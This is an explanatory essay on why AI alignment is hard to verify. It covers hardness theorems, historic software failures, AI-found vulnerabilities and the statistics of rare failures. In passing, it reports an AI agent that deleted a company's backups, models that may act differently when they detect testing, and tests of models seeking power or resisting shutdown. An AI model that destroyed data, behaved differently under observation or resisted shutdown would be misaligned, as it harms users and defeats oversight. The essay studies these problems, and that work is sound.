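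Methods are improving. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, studied how to find the worst result softmax could produce when only the range of each attention score is known. They proved that in the worst case each score is at the top or bottom of its range, and that after sorting, the number of combinations to check grows only in proportion to the number of scores. But they tested this on attention networks that classify tiny pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects.

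A much stronger hardness result applies to an idealised transformer in which each attention step copies information from a single position in the text. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a network accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the number of steps that any general method needs in the worst case therefore grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where N is the size of the network. The problem is this hard because a small network can check whether a text lists the numbers in order up to an enormous total. If the network accepts only complete lists, the shortest text it accepts can have more than 2 to the power 2ⁿ tokens, where *n* sets the size of the counter. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

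No real model can read a text that long. If the harmful text has to fit into the model's maximum length, a single run is enough to confirm it, and the problem has the kind of difficulty that Katz and colleagues found. Bergsträßer and colleagues also report a 2026 proof by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for transformers whose numbers can have any finite number of digits, but real models use a fixed number of digits.

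### The dispute over verifying alignment

An AI system is aligned if it does what people intend. Several authors have concluded from these theorems that nobody can verify alignment. Agarwal argues that an alignment checker can do any two of the following but not all three: never approve a misaligned system, approve every aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time.

Part of the argument rests on how much work checking takes, and part on a tester being able to try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates the second part with a program that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The program counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Versions with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no number in that gap cannot tell them apart. This is a good argument about testing from outside,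 but someone with full access can read θ in the code.

Agarwal's own experiment used that access to check a small network with 32 hidden units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. The checker fed whole ranges of numbers through the network. If an input lies between 0.5 and 0.75 and its weight is 2, for example, their product lies between 1 and 1.5. The checker certified up to 49% of the region, which contains infinitely many inputs. On larger parts of the region, its crude estimates made the ranges too wide to reach a verdict. A more exact method might have succeeded there, but it would have needed more computation.

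*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) surveys the hardness results and concludes that alignment is not solvable in general, but that some restricted systems may be easy to check. Großmann defends the focus on worst cases because a guarantee has to hold even in rare and difficult situations. This reasoning holds for the inputs to a given assistant, since an attacker may choose the worst one. But the theorems are also about the worst case among all programs or networks, whereas a developer needs a guarantee for only one assistant and can design it to be easier to check.

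*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and presents five lines of proof that alignment itself is impossible. The lack of a general checker would not support this conclusion, because a program can behave well even if nobody can prove that it does.

Fox disputes a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), who used Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, and the halting problem to argue that nobody can guarantee control of such machines. Rice's theorem covers only properties determined by what a program outputs. Fox suspects that intelligence also depends on speed, since few people would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Two programs can compute the same function at different speeds, so the theorem would not apply to intelligence in this sense.

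Fox presents this as a conjecture, and it would show only that the question is open. Fox also proves that some properties outside the scope of Rice's theorem are still undecidable. The conjecture does not help the owner of the file assistant, because whether the assistant ever outputs a deletion command depends only on its outputs.

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but recommend building AI systems that avoid it. They would assemble systems from parts with proven properties and make sure every system halts. They also propose a second program, the judge, that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. If the judge always halts, the combined system satisfies the judge's standard whatever the model does. This could work well for backups, since a short program can block every command that would change the backup folder. It is much harder to write a judge for instructions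 such as "do nothing the owner would object to".

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a halting design makes only one fixed system checkable. A general AI would rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell for every such system whether its next version will still be safe. A supervising AI would not help, in this view, because it would need the same scrutiny. This is a serious objection to issuing a permanent certificate for a system that keeps learning. But a developer could refuse any update that lacks a new proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita argues that such restrictions sacrifice generality, though many developers might accept that where a failure would be irreversible.

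### Processes without a shortcut

Even if a question about a program is decidable, running the program may be the only way to answer it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps faster than working through every step. The orbit of a single planet around its star is reducible, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in 1,000 years without calculating its position on each day in between. Wolfram suspects that many complex systems allow no such shortcut.

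His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Under Rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these statements is true: its left neighbour is 1; the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

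| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

The middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues in a way that looks random. Anyone can read the whole rule in a second, but knowing it gives no obvious way to find the millionth value without computing the earlier ones. Rule 110 can simulate any computer. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, it was the only one of the 256 rules they knew to have been proved irreducible.

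Irreducibility matters little to someone who has a model's weights and wants to predict a single answer, because they can quickly run the model in a sandbox. It matters more if they want to predict the result of a training run before paying for it, or the result of a long task in which the model's actions change its later inputs.

### Asking a coarser question

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for shortcuts by giving up detail. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, a procedure physicists call coarse-graining. They then looked for a simpler rule B that would predict the coarse cells. If A is the original rule and P is the map from blocks to coarse cells, they required that

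P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x))

for every row x. Here Aᴺ means N steps of the original rule. In words, running the detailed system for N steps and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and running the simple rule once.

This works for Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. Under this rule a cell becomes 1 only if all three old values are 1, or if just the left or just the right neighbour is 1. So three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore used blocks of three and gave a coarse cell the value 1 only if its whole block was 1s. The coarse cells obey Rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. A solid stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end at every step, so a stretch of 1,001 is three cells wide after 499 steps. Anyone can calculate this without running the automaton, even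 though the smaller patterns around the stretch look random.

They found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which they found none, and they did not know whether a larger search would succeed. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the systematic search from blocks of four to blocks of seven and found 56 new coarse-grainings between rules. Song and Grochow had no way to prove that they had found them all.

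Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified the irreducible Rule 110 to a rule under which every cell becomes 0, but only by tracking the pattern 01010, which Rule 110 never produces after the starting row. They call this prediction trivial. *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates the result when it cites this research as showing that even Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at a coarse level. Simplifying Rule 146 gives a more useful prediction, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible. The work does show that a system can be unpredictable in detail and still obey a simple rule for some coarser quantity. Researchers still have to find that quantity, and it may not be one they care about.

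### Is physics any better off?

Physicists face undecidable questions too. Fox describes the widely held view that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything a physical process can. Physical systems can also be computers. Before 1994, a physicist who knew the state of every atom in a laptop running the Fermat search would have been no better than a programmer at predicting whether the search would end.

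Undecidability also arises in models of matter. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every model in a certain class of infinite two-dimensional quantum materials, whether it has a spectral gap. A spectral gap is a gap between the lowest possible energy and the next, and it strongly affects how a material behaves at low temperatures. Their proof encodes a computer program in the forces between neighbouring particles, so that the gap depends on whether the program halts. Physicists have nonetheless proved that particular models have a gap, just as Wiles proved that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would never halt.

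Gases are a more familiar case. According to *Prediction*, the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the gas laws still hold because they describe averages. *Prediction* adds that regularities in training, such as the way the loss falls as models grow, also describe averages.

The theorems therefore give physicists no advantage in principle. In practice, physicists have had more freedom to choose their questions. They have made much of their progress on systems and quantities that turned out to be simple, and could leave the rest for later. An AI developer who wants to know whether an assistant will delete a backup has to answer that question about that assistant, even if some other quantity would be easier to predict. Averages may not help either, because a single unlikely token can cause the deletion. Unlike an engineer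 forecasting how air will move, the developer may also face an attacker who spends weeks looking for the one text that makes the assistant fail.

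## Why does software still fail when its source is readable and its execution repeatable?

Attackers also search ordinary programs for inputs that make them fail, and the engineers who defend those programs have long had the advantages now claimed for AI research. They can read all the source code, pause the program at any instruction, change a value and run it again. They also have more theory to work with, because people designed both the programs and the computers that run them. Yet some of the most closely examined programs in the world have contained serious faults for decades.

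### Two old bugs in well-read code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes faults that Anthropic's model found in widely used programs. One was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered connections over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic.

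When a computer sends data over TCP, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the ranges still missing, called holes. When a report comes in, the code deletes any holes that have been filled and adds any new hole the report reveals to the end of the list.

This code contained two errors. It checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. That was usually harmless, because reporting that bytes −5 to 10 have arrived has the same effect as reporting bytes 1 to 10. The code also crashed if a single report both deleted the only hole and added a new one, because it tried to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed. That combination looked impossible, since the reported range would have to start no later than the hole and also after the highest byte already acknowledged.

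But byte numbers have 32 bits and start again from zero after about 4.3 billion, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD's code compared two numbers by subtracting them and looking at the sign, which works only if they are less than half a turn apart. On a 12-hour clock, this rule correctly puts 10 before 1. It also puts 7 after 2 and before 12, because both gaps are five hours. So if the hole starts at 12 and the highest acknowledged byte is at 2, a range starting at 7 passes both tests. Genuine ranges never start that far away, but the missing check let an attacker send one that did.

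The other fault was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. It first fills the table with 65,535, the largest number an entry can hold, to mark blocks not yet assigned to a slice. Ordinary frames have only a few slices, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536, numbered from 0, so that the last slice has the same number as the marker. The decoder then treats a neighbouring block that does not exist as part of that slice, writes outside its own memory and crashes. The marker dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it dangerous.

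Anyone could read this OpenBSD code, but each piece looked reasonable alone. A reviewer who noticed the missing check could argue that a strange start value did no harm, and one who noticed the possible crash could argue that no genuine report would cause it. To see the attack, a reviewer had to consider both errors together with the way the code compares numbers.

Security researchers also test programs by fuzzing, or feeding them millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic, reports that fuzzers had run the faulty part of FFmpeg five million times without triggering the fault. Triggering it takes a frame with 65,536 slices, which a random file is very unlikely to contain.

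The searches that found these faults were cheap. Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

### A rocket, a radiation machine and an update

Those two faults could be found from the code alone, but finding the one that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996 required information that was not in the code. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the fault to navigation software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number stayed safely below this limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained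 horizontal speed five times as fast, which pushed the number over the limit.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the number became too large in a calculation that no longer served any purpose. The navigation computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup computer had failed a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up.

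Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables at risk and protected four, but left the other three because they believed these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that they had checked this against any trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the software's specification. A ground test with simulated signals for the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. After the explosion, investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with data from the flight.

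The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between 1985 and 1987 because of a timing problem. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which draws on lawsuits, government records and letters.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during most of that time. The screen showed the corrected treatment, but some parts of the machine were set for electrons and others were still set for X-rays, which use a far stronger beam. The patient died of the overdose five months later. In April the same thing happened to a second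 patient, who died within three weeks.

After the first Tyler accident, engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they discovered that the error occurred only when she typed fast. An AECL engineer still could not reproduce it until the physicist told him to type faster.

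The older Therac-20 had the same bug, but there it only blew fuses, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. In its safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, but did not justify the figure. Leveson writes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

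In a more recent case, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. CrowdStrike's own *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one file defined a detection rule with 21 input fields, while the program supplied only 20 values. All the test cases, and the first rules that customers received, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. The July update contained a rule that required a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike had also sent the rule to all its customers without trying it on a small group first.

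### What the source code could have revealed

Engineers who set out to find these faults in the source would have needed different kinds of knowledge.

| Failure | Kind of fault | What an engineer needed besides the source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Coding error | Nothing |
| FFmpeg | Coding error | Nothing |
| CrowdStrike | Coding error that unvaried tests concealed | Nothing, since the company's own files contained both the 20 and the 21 |
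| Therac-25 | Coding error in a machine without independent safeguards | How fast operators type, and what the beam does if the settings disagree |
| Ariane 5 | Wrong specification, and an environment nobody had tested | The new rocket's trajectory |

Source access helps most with coding errors. CrowdStrike, for example, now counts the fields automatically whenever it builds the program. But Leveson and Turner wrote in 1993 that most computer-related accidents had not involved coding errors. More often, the requirements had omitted something or mishandled a condition in the program's environment.

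The same distinction applies to AI agents. One agent deleted PocketOS's backups. Studying its weights could not have revealed how the hosting service stored those backups, just as studying Ariane 4's software could not have revealed Ariane 5's trajectory.

### Replaying failures and simulating new ones

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Tyler accident partly because the machine kept little record of it. Leveson notes that the machine had too little memory for proper logs. Programmers can now use record-and-replay debuggers such as Mozilla's rr. rr records everything that enters a program from outside, including files, network data and the time, as well as the order in which the program's threads run. It can then repeat the run exactly, as often as needed. If the program crashed because a value was wrong, the programmer can run it backwards to the instruction that wrote the value. After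 the first accident, a recording like this would have given AECL the operator's keystrokes and their timing.

A recording contains only failures that have already happened. To find others before customers do, the developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs on many machines, built a simulator that runs a whole cluster in a single program. It simulates the network, disks and clock, and a random seed determines when messages arrive late or machines break down. The developers can try far more combinations of failures than they would meet in ordinary use, and can repeat any failed run from its seed. Engineers call this deterministic simulation testing. It is much like giving the file assistant thousands of full disks in a sandbox and saving the seed of every run.

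A simulator omits whatever its builders did not think of or chose to leave out. Ariane 5's engineers ran many simulated flights, but with a simplified model of the navigation system instead of the real one, so the simulations never ran the code that failed.

### Programs with proofs

Despite Rice's theorem, programmers can prove that particular programs behave correctly on every input. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers wrote a precise specification and used a proof checker to confirm that the C code does what the specification requires and nothing else. On some processors, the proof extends to the binary code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that, on a correctly configured system, one program cannot read or change another's data without permission.

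The seL4 project reports that the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in its kernel have had no functional error since the team completed the proof in 2009. Developers found small defects in every kind of code that the proof left out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these gaps, which on ARM processors include about 340 lines of low-level code and 1,200 lines that start the system. The proof also assumes that the hardware works and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. It does not rule out that a program could obtain secret data by timing operations.

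seL4's developers also warn that proofs establish what their authors stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Proving that Ariane's software met its specification would not have saved the rocket if the specification ignored the trajectory. The attempt might have helped, though. To prove that the number always fitted into 16 bits, engineers would have had to write down a limit on the horizontal speed, and someone could then have compared that limit with Ariane 5's flight plan.

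The first seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half. In the last stage, the team found 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had also turned up in testing and other checks. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

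CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, has a proof that the translated program behaves as the original does. Researchers tested it with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They gave each program to several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tested. But in CompCert's middle stages, where the proof applied, they found no wrong translations after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that proofs prevent bugs, because the researchers were trying to break those stages and had found such errors in all the other compilers.

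The bugs they found in CompCert lay outside the proof or in its assumptions. Six were in an early stage of the compiler that the proof did not yet cover. Two others occurred because the mathematical description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, so the compiler produced instructions that the processor could not carry out.

### Bug-hunting and verification in 2026

The OpenBSD fault stayed hidden for 27 years even though anyone could read the code, and a language model found it within about 1,000 runs. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source in a container with no internet access and, in effect, asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. They reported finding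 thousands of serious vulnerabilities this way. Claude Code, an older Anthropic product, helped to find a flaw in Linux that had gone unnoticed for 23 years, as *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes.

Models have also become much better at turning flaws into attacks. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test on known Firefox crashes. Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks in 181 of 250 attempts, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so not all of these attacks would have worked on an ordinary user's computer.

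The models did so well partly because they could check their guesses. Address Sanitizer, a widely used tool, detects when a running program accesses memory it should not. If a model reports a memory error with an input that triggers it, the tool confirms the error automatically. Anthropic had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were real.

People still have to judge how serious a bug is and repair it. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Fixing faults had not kept pace with finding them when Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, and developers had fully patched less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

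Models can now write formal proofs too, and a proof checker can confirm each proof without anyone having to trust the model. This could greatly reduce the labour that made seL4 so expensive, though people would still have to decide what to prove. lean-zip, a compression program written in the proof language Lean, has proofs covering compression and decompression, but a researcher still found two flaws. One was in the part that reads file headers, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct.

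### How a network differs from a program

This record supports the optimists in one respect, because access that people had for decades became far more useful once they had better tools and cheap AI labour. The same may happen with neural networks, where researchers already use models to label features inside other models. But people looking for bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg had two advantages that researchers lack when they examine a network.

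People write programs in parts that each have a purpose. A programmer gave OpenBSD's code a list of "holes" to keep track of missing bytes, and a reader who knows this can ask whether the code does so correctly. The fault takes only a few paragraphs to explain because the parts of the code already have names. Nobody designed the parts of a neural network, so researchers must work out what they do before they can ask whether one is wrong.

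The difference also affects repairs. A programmer can fix OpenBSD by adding the missing check and can see which other code depends on it. A developer who trains the file assistant not to delete backups adjusts many weights at once, and other behaviour that depends on the same weights may change too. The developer then has to retest the assistant, including on tasks unrelated to backups.

Memory errors can also be checked automatically, and Address Sanitizer could confirm all 112 Firefox bugs without any information about what people wanted. A short program could likewise detect a missing backup, but no tool can measure whether the assistant has acted well in other ways. Suppose an AI auditor reports that the assistant deleted an old draft to free up space. The owner may have wanted the space more than the draft, or may have needed the draft for a court case, so someone who knows the owner's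 wishes would have to judge each of the auditor's reports.

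## How rare a failure can mass testing rule out?

A short program can detect a missing backup, so a developer can give the file assistant a very large number of sandbox tasks and automatically count the backups it loses. If it loses none, the assistant may be safe, or its failures may be too rare for the test to have caught one. The number of tasks limits how common such failures can be.

### The rule of three

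Let *p* be the probability that a task ends with a lost backup. The probability that *n* independent tasks all end well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

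p ≈ 3/n

After *n* tests without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A million tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to three per million tasks. If customers then give the assistant a billion tasks a day, it could lose up to 3,000 backups a day. It could also lose none, and the developer can't tell which from the tests.

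The developer may want to promise that *N* tasks will cause no more than one loss on average. That requires *p* to be below 1/*N*, and showing this takes about 3*N* tests with no failures. Covering one day of use takes three billion tests, and covering a year takes more than a trillion.

### Ten billion hours

Engineers have met this problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for a failure. By the rule of three, they would need three times as much testing, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the system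 meets the requirement.

A requirement of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Some engineers hoped to need fewer tests by extrapolating from a program's history of repairs, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage of debugging and on 0.077% at the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the failure rates:

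ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415k

Here *k* is the number of bugs removed, and each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. If the system handles ten inputs a second, it must fail on no more than one input in 360 trillion, and the line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But testers have to see a bug before they can remove it. The 23rd would show up about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

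They did find one case in which testing becomes practical. The expected time until a test reveals a failure is

test time ≈ R × K × t / P

where *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* the number of inputs per hour in real use, *t* the length of the mission in hours and *P* the permitted probability of failure. A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail, so each input can have a higher failure probability. If every test takes a tenth of a second, the time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one a month. Butler and Finelli doubted that many real systems would benefit, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and testers also have to check every answer.

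### How much cheap copies help

Butler and Finelli wrote that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems. An AI developer can start thousands of copies of a model at once. If a sandbox task takes 30 seconds and costs one cent, 10,000 copies can complete three billion tasks in 104 days for $30 million. If none of the tasks fails, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below one in a billion per task.

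This would be very useful for a system that makes one important decision a month, but for an assistant with a billion tasks a day, it covers a single day of use. Cheaper computing doesn't close this gap, because the developer can afford to run more tests but customers can also afford to give the model more work.

The developer also needs a reliable way to check the results. If an automatic checker detects only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it raises a false alarm on one task in 10,000, three billion tasks produce 300,000 false alarms to investigate.

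### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked how likely a system with a clean record is to keep it. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where *t₀* is the number of hours the system has already run without failing. If *t* equals *t₀*, the result is one half. A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of clean testing. The same formula, counting tasks instead of hours, gives an assistant with a million clean tests a 0.1% chance of getting through a billion-task day without a failure.

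An observer with good reasons to expect reliability can be more optimistic, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests. In one example, people who want to show that a system will typically run for a million hours before failing, but who test it for only 1,000 hours, must already believe the million-hour figure before they start. A good theory could justify that belief, but a good track record helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, the estimated probability that the next one will also be reliable enough is 11/12, or about 92%.

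Repairs help less and less as testing continues, because common faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units during debugging, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply carry over their confidence in the old version. If the developer retrains the assistant after a lost backup, the earlier clean tests were run on a different model.

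### Testing under the wrong conditions

All these calculations assume that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the system will be given in use, and this assumption is usually the first to fail. Suppose one customer in 1,000 keeps backups on a network drive, and the assistant deletes the backup in 1% of those customers' tasks. Overall it deletes 10 backups per million tasks, or 10,000 a day. If the sandbox never includes a network drive, a million tests can all pass, which would put the upper limit at three losses per million. A billion clean tests would lower the limit to three per billion, even further below the true rate.

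If the sandbox includes network drives, but too rarely, the developer can correct the limit. When no input is more than *r* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most *r* times the probability in the tests, so the limit becomes 3*r*/*n*. If network drives are 100 times too rare in the tests, a million tests without a failure can only rule out failure rates above 300 per million. If the tests leave out an input entirely, no value of *r* is large enough. CrowdStrike's tests, for example, left out the kind of rule that later caused the crash.

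Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. A bridge engineer can test a part under a heavier load than it will ever carry, but software has no general equivalent of load. It fails on specific combinations of events that may look ordinary.

Developers can make their tests much more realistic by drawing them from recent conversations, as OpenAI does. These tests still leave out new kinds of customers, and attackers who adapt to the new model. And if a model can detect that it is being tested, even a perfect copy of last month's requests may not show how it will behave in use.

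### Forecasting from near misses

When a developer only counts failures, a query with a 1% chance of causing one looks the same as a query with almost no chance. Jones and colleagues recover this difference by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

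log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line to larger *n*.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 typically has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a failure, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and if the trend follows a straight line, it will halve again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is then 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. The developer can therefore anticipate failures even if no test has produced one.

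Jones and colleagues mainly tested their method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Some errors were far larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues' method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

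This improves on counting, but the experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would mean extending it by six. Jones and colleagues think the method could work over that range, but they warn that ten points may not capture the shape of the tail. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries.

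The method also depends on some test requests coming close to causing the failure. If an assistant deletes backups only in response to one odd phrasing, every other request may have a negligible probability of causing a deletion. The scores from an ordinary test then won't show that the trigger exists.

### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

All of this needs only the model's outputs and sometimes its token probabilities, not its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, is trying to do better by analysing the network itself. Its work directly tests whether full access gives researchers an advantage over running the model many times.

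The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

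It is dangerous to assume that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli discuss safety systems that run three programs, each written by a separate team, and use the majority's output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ruling out such joint failures takes about as many tests as testers had hoped to avoid. ARC wants to establish from a model's weights which parts of its computation are independent.

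Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token when the input was a random sequence of tokens. They used small trained language models with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, and they selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

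The best methods used *importance sampling*. The computer uses gradients to find inputs that make the rare token more likely, tries these more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this afterwards:

P(rare output) = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × hit(x)

Here *p*(*x*) is the natural probability of input *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the search tries it, and hit(*x*) is 1 if the model outputs the rare token and 0 otherwise. If the search tries an input 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, each try gets a weight of 1/1,000.

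Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the token, so Wu and Hilton also tried a method that splits the network's final activations into two parts and treats them as independent. The method combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

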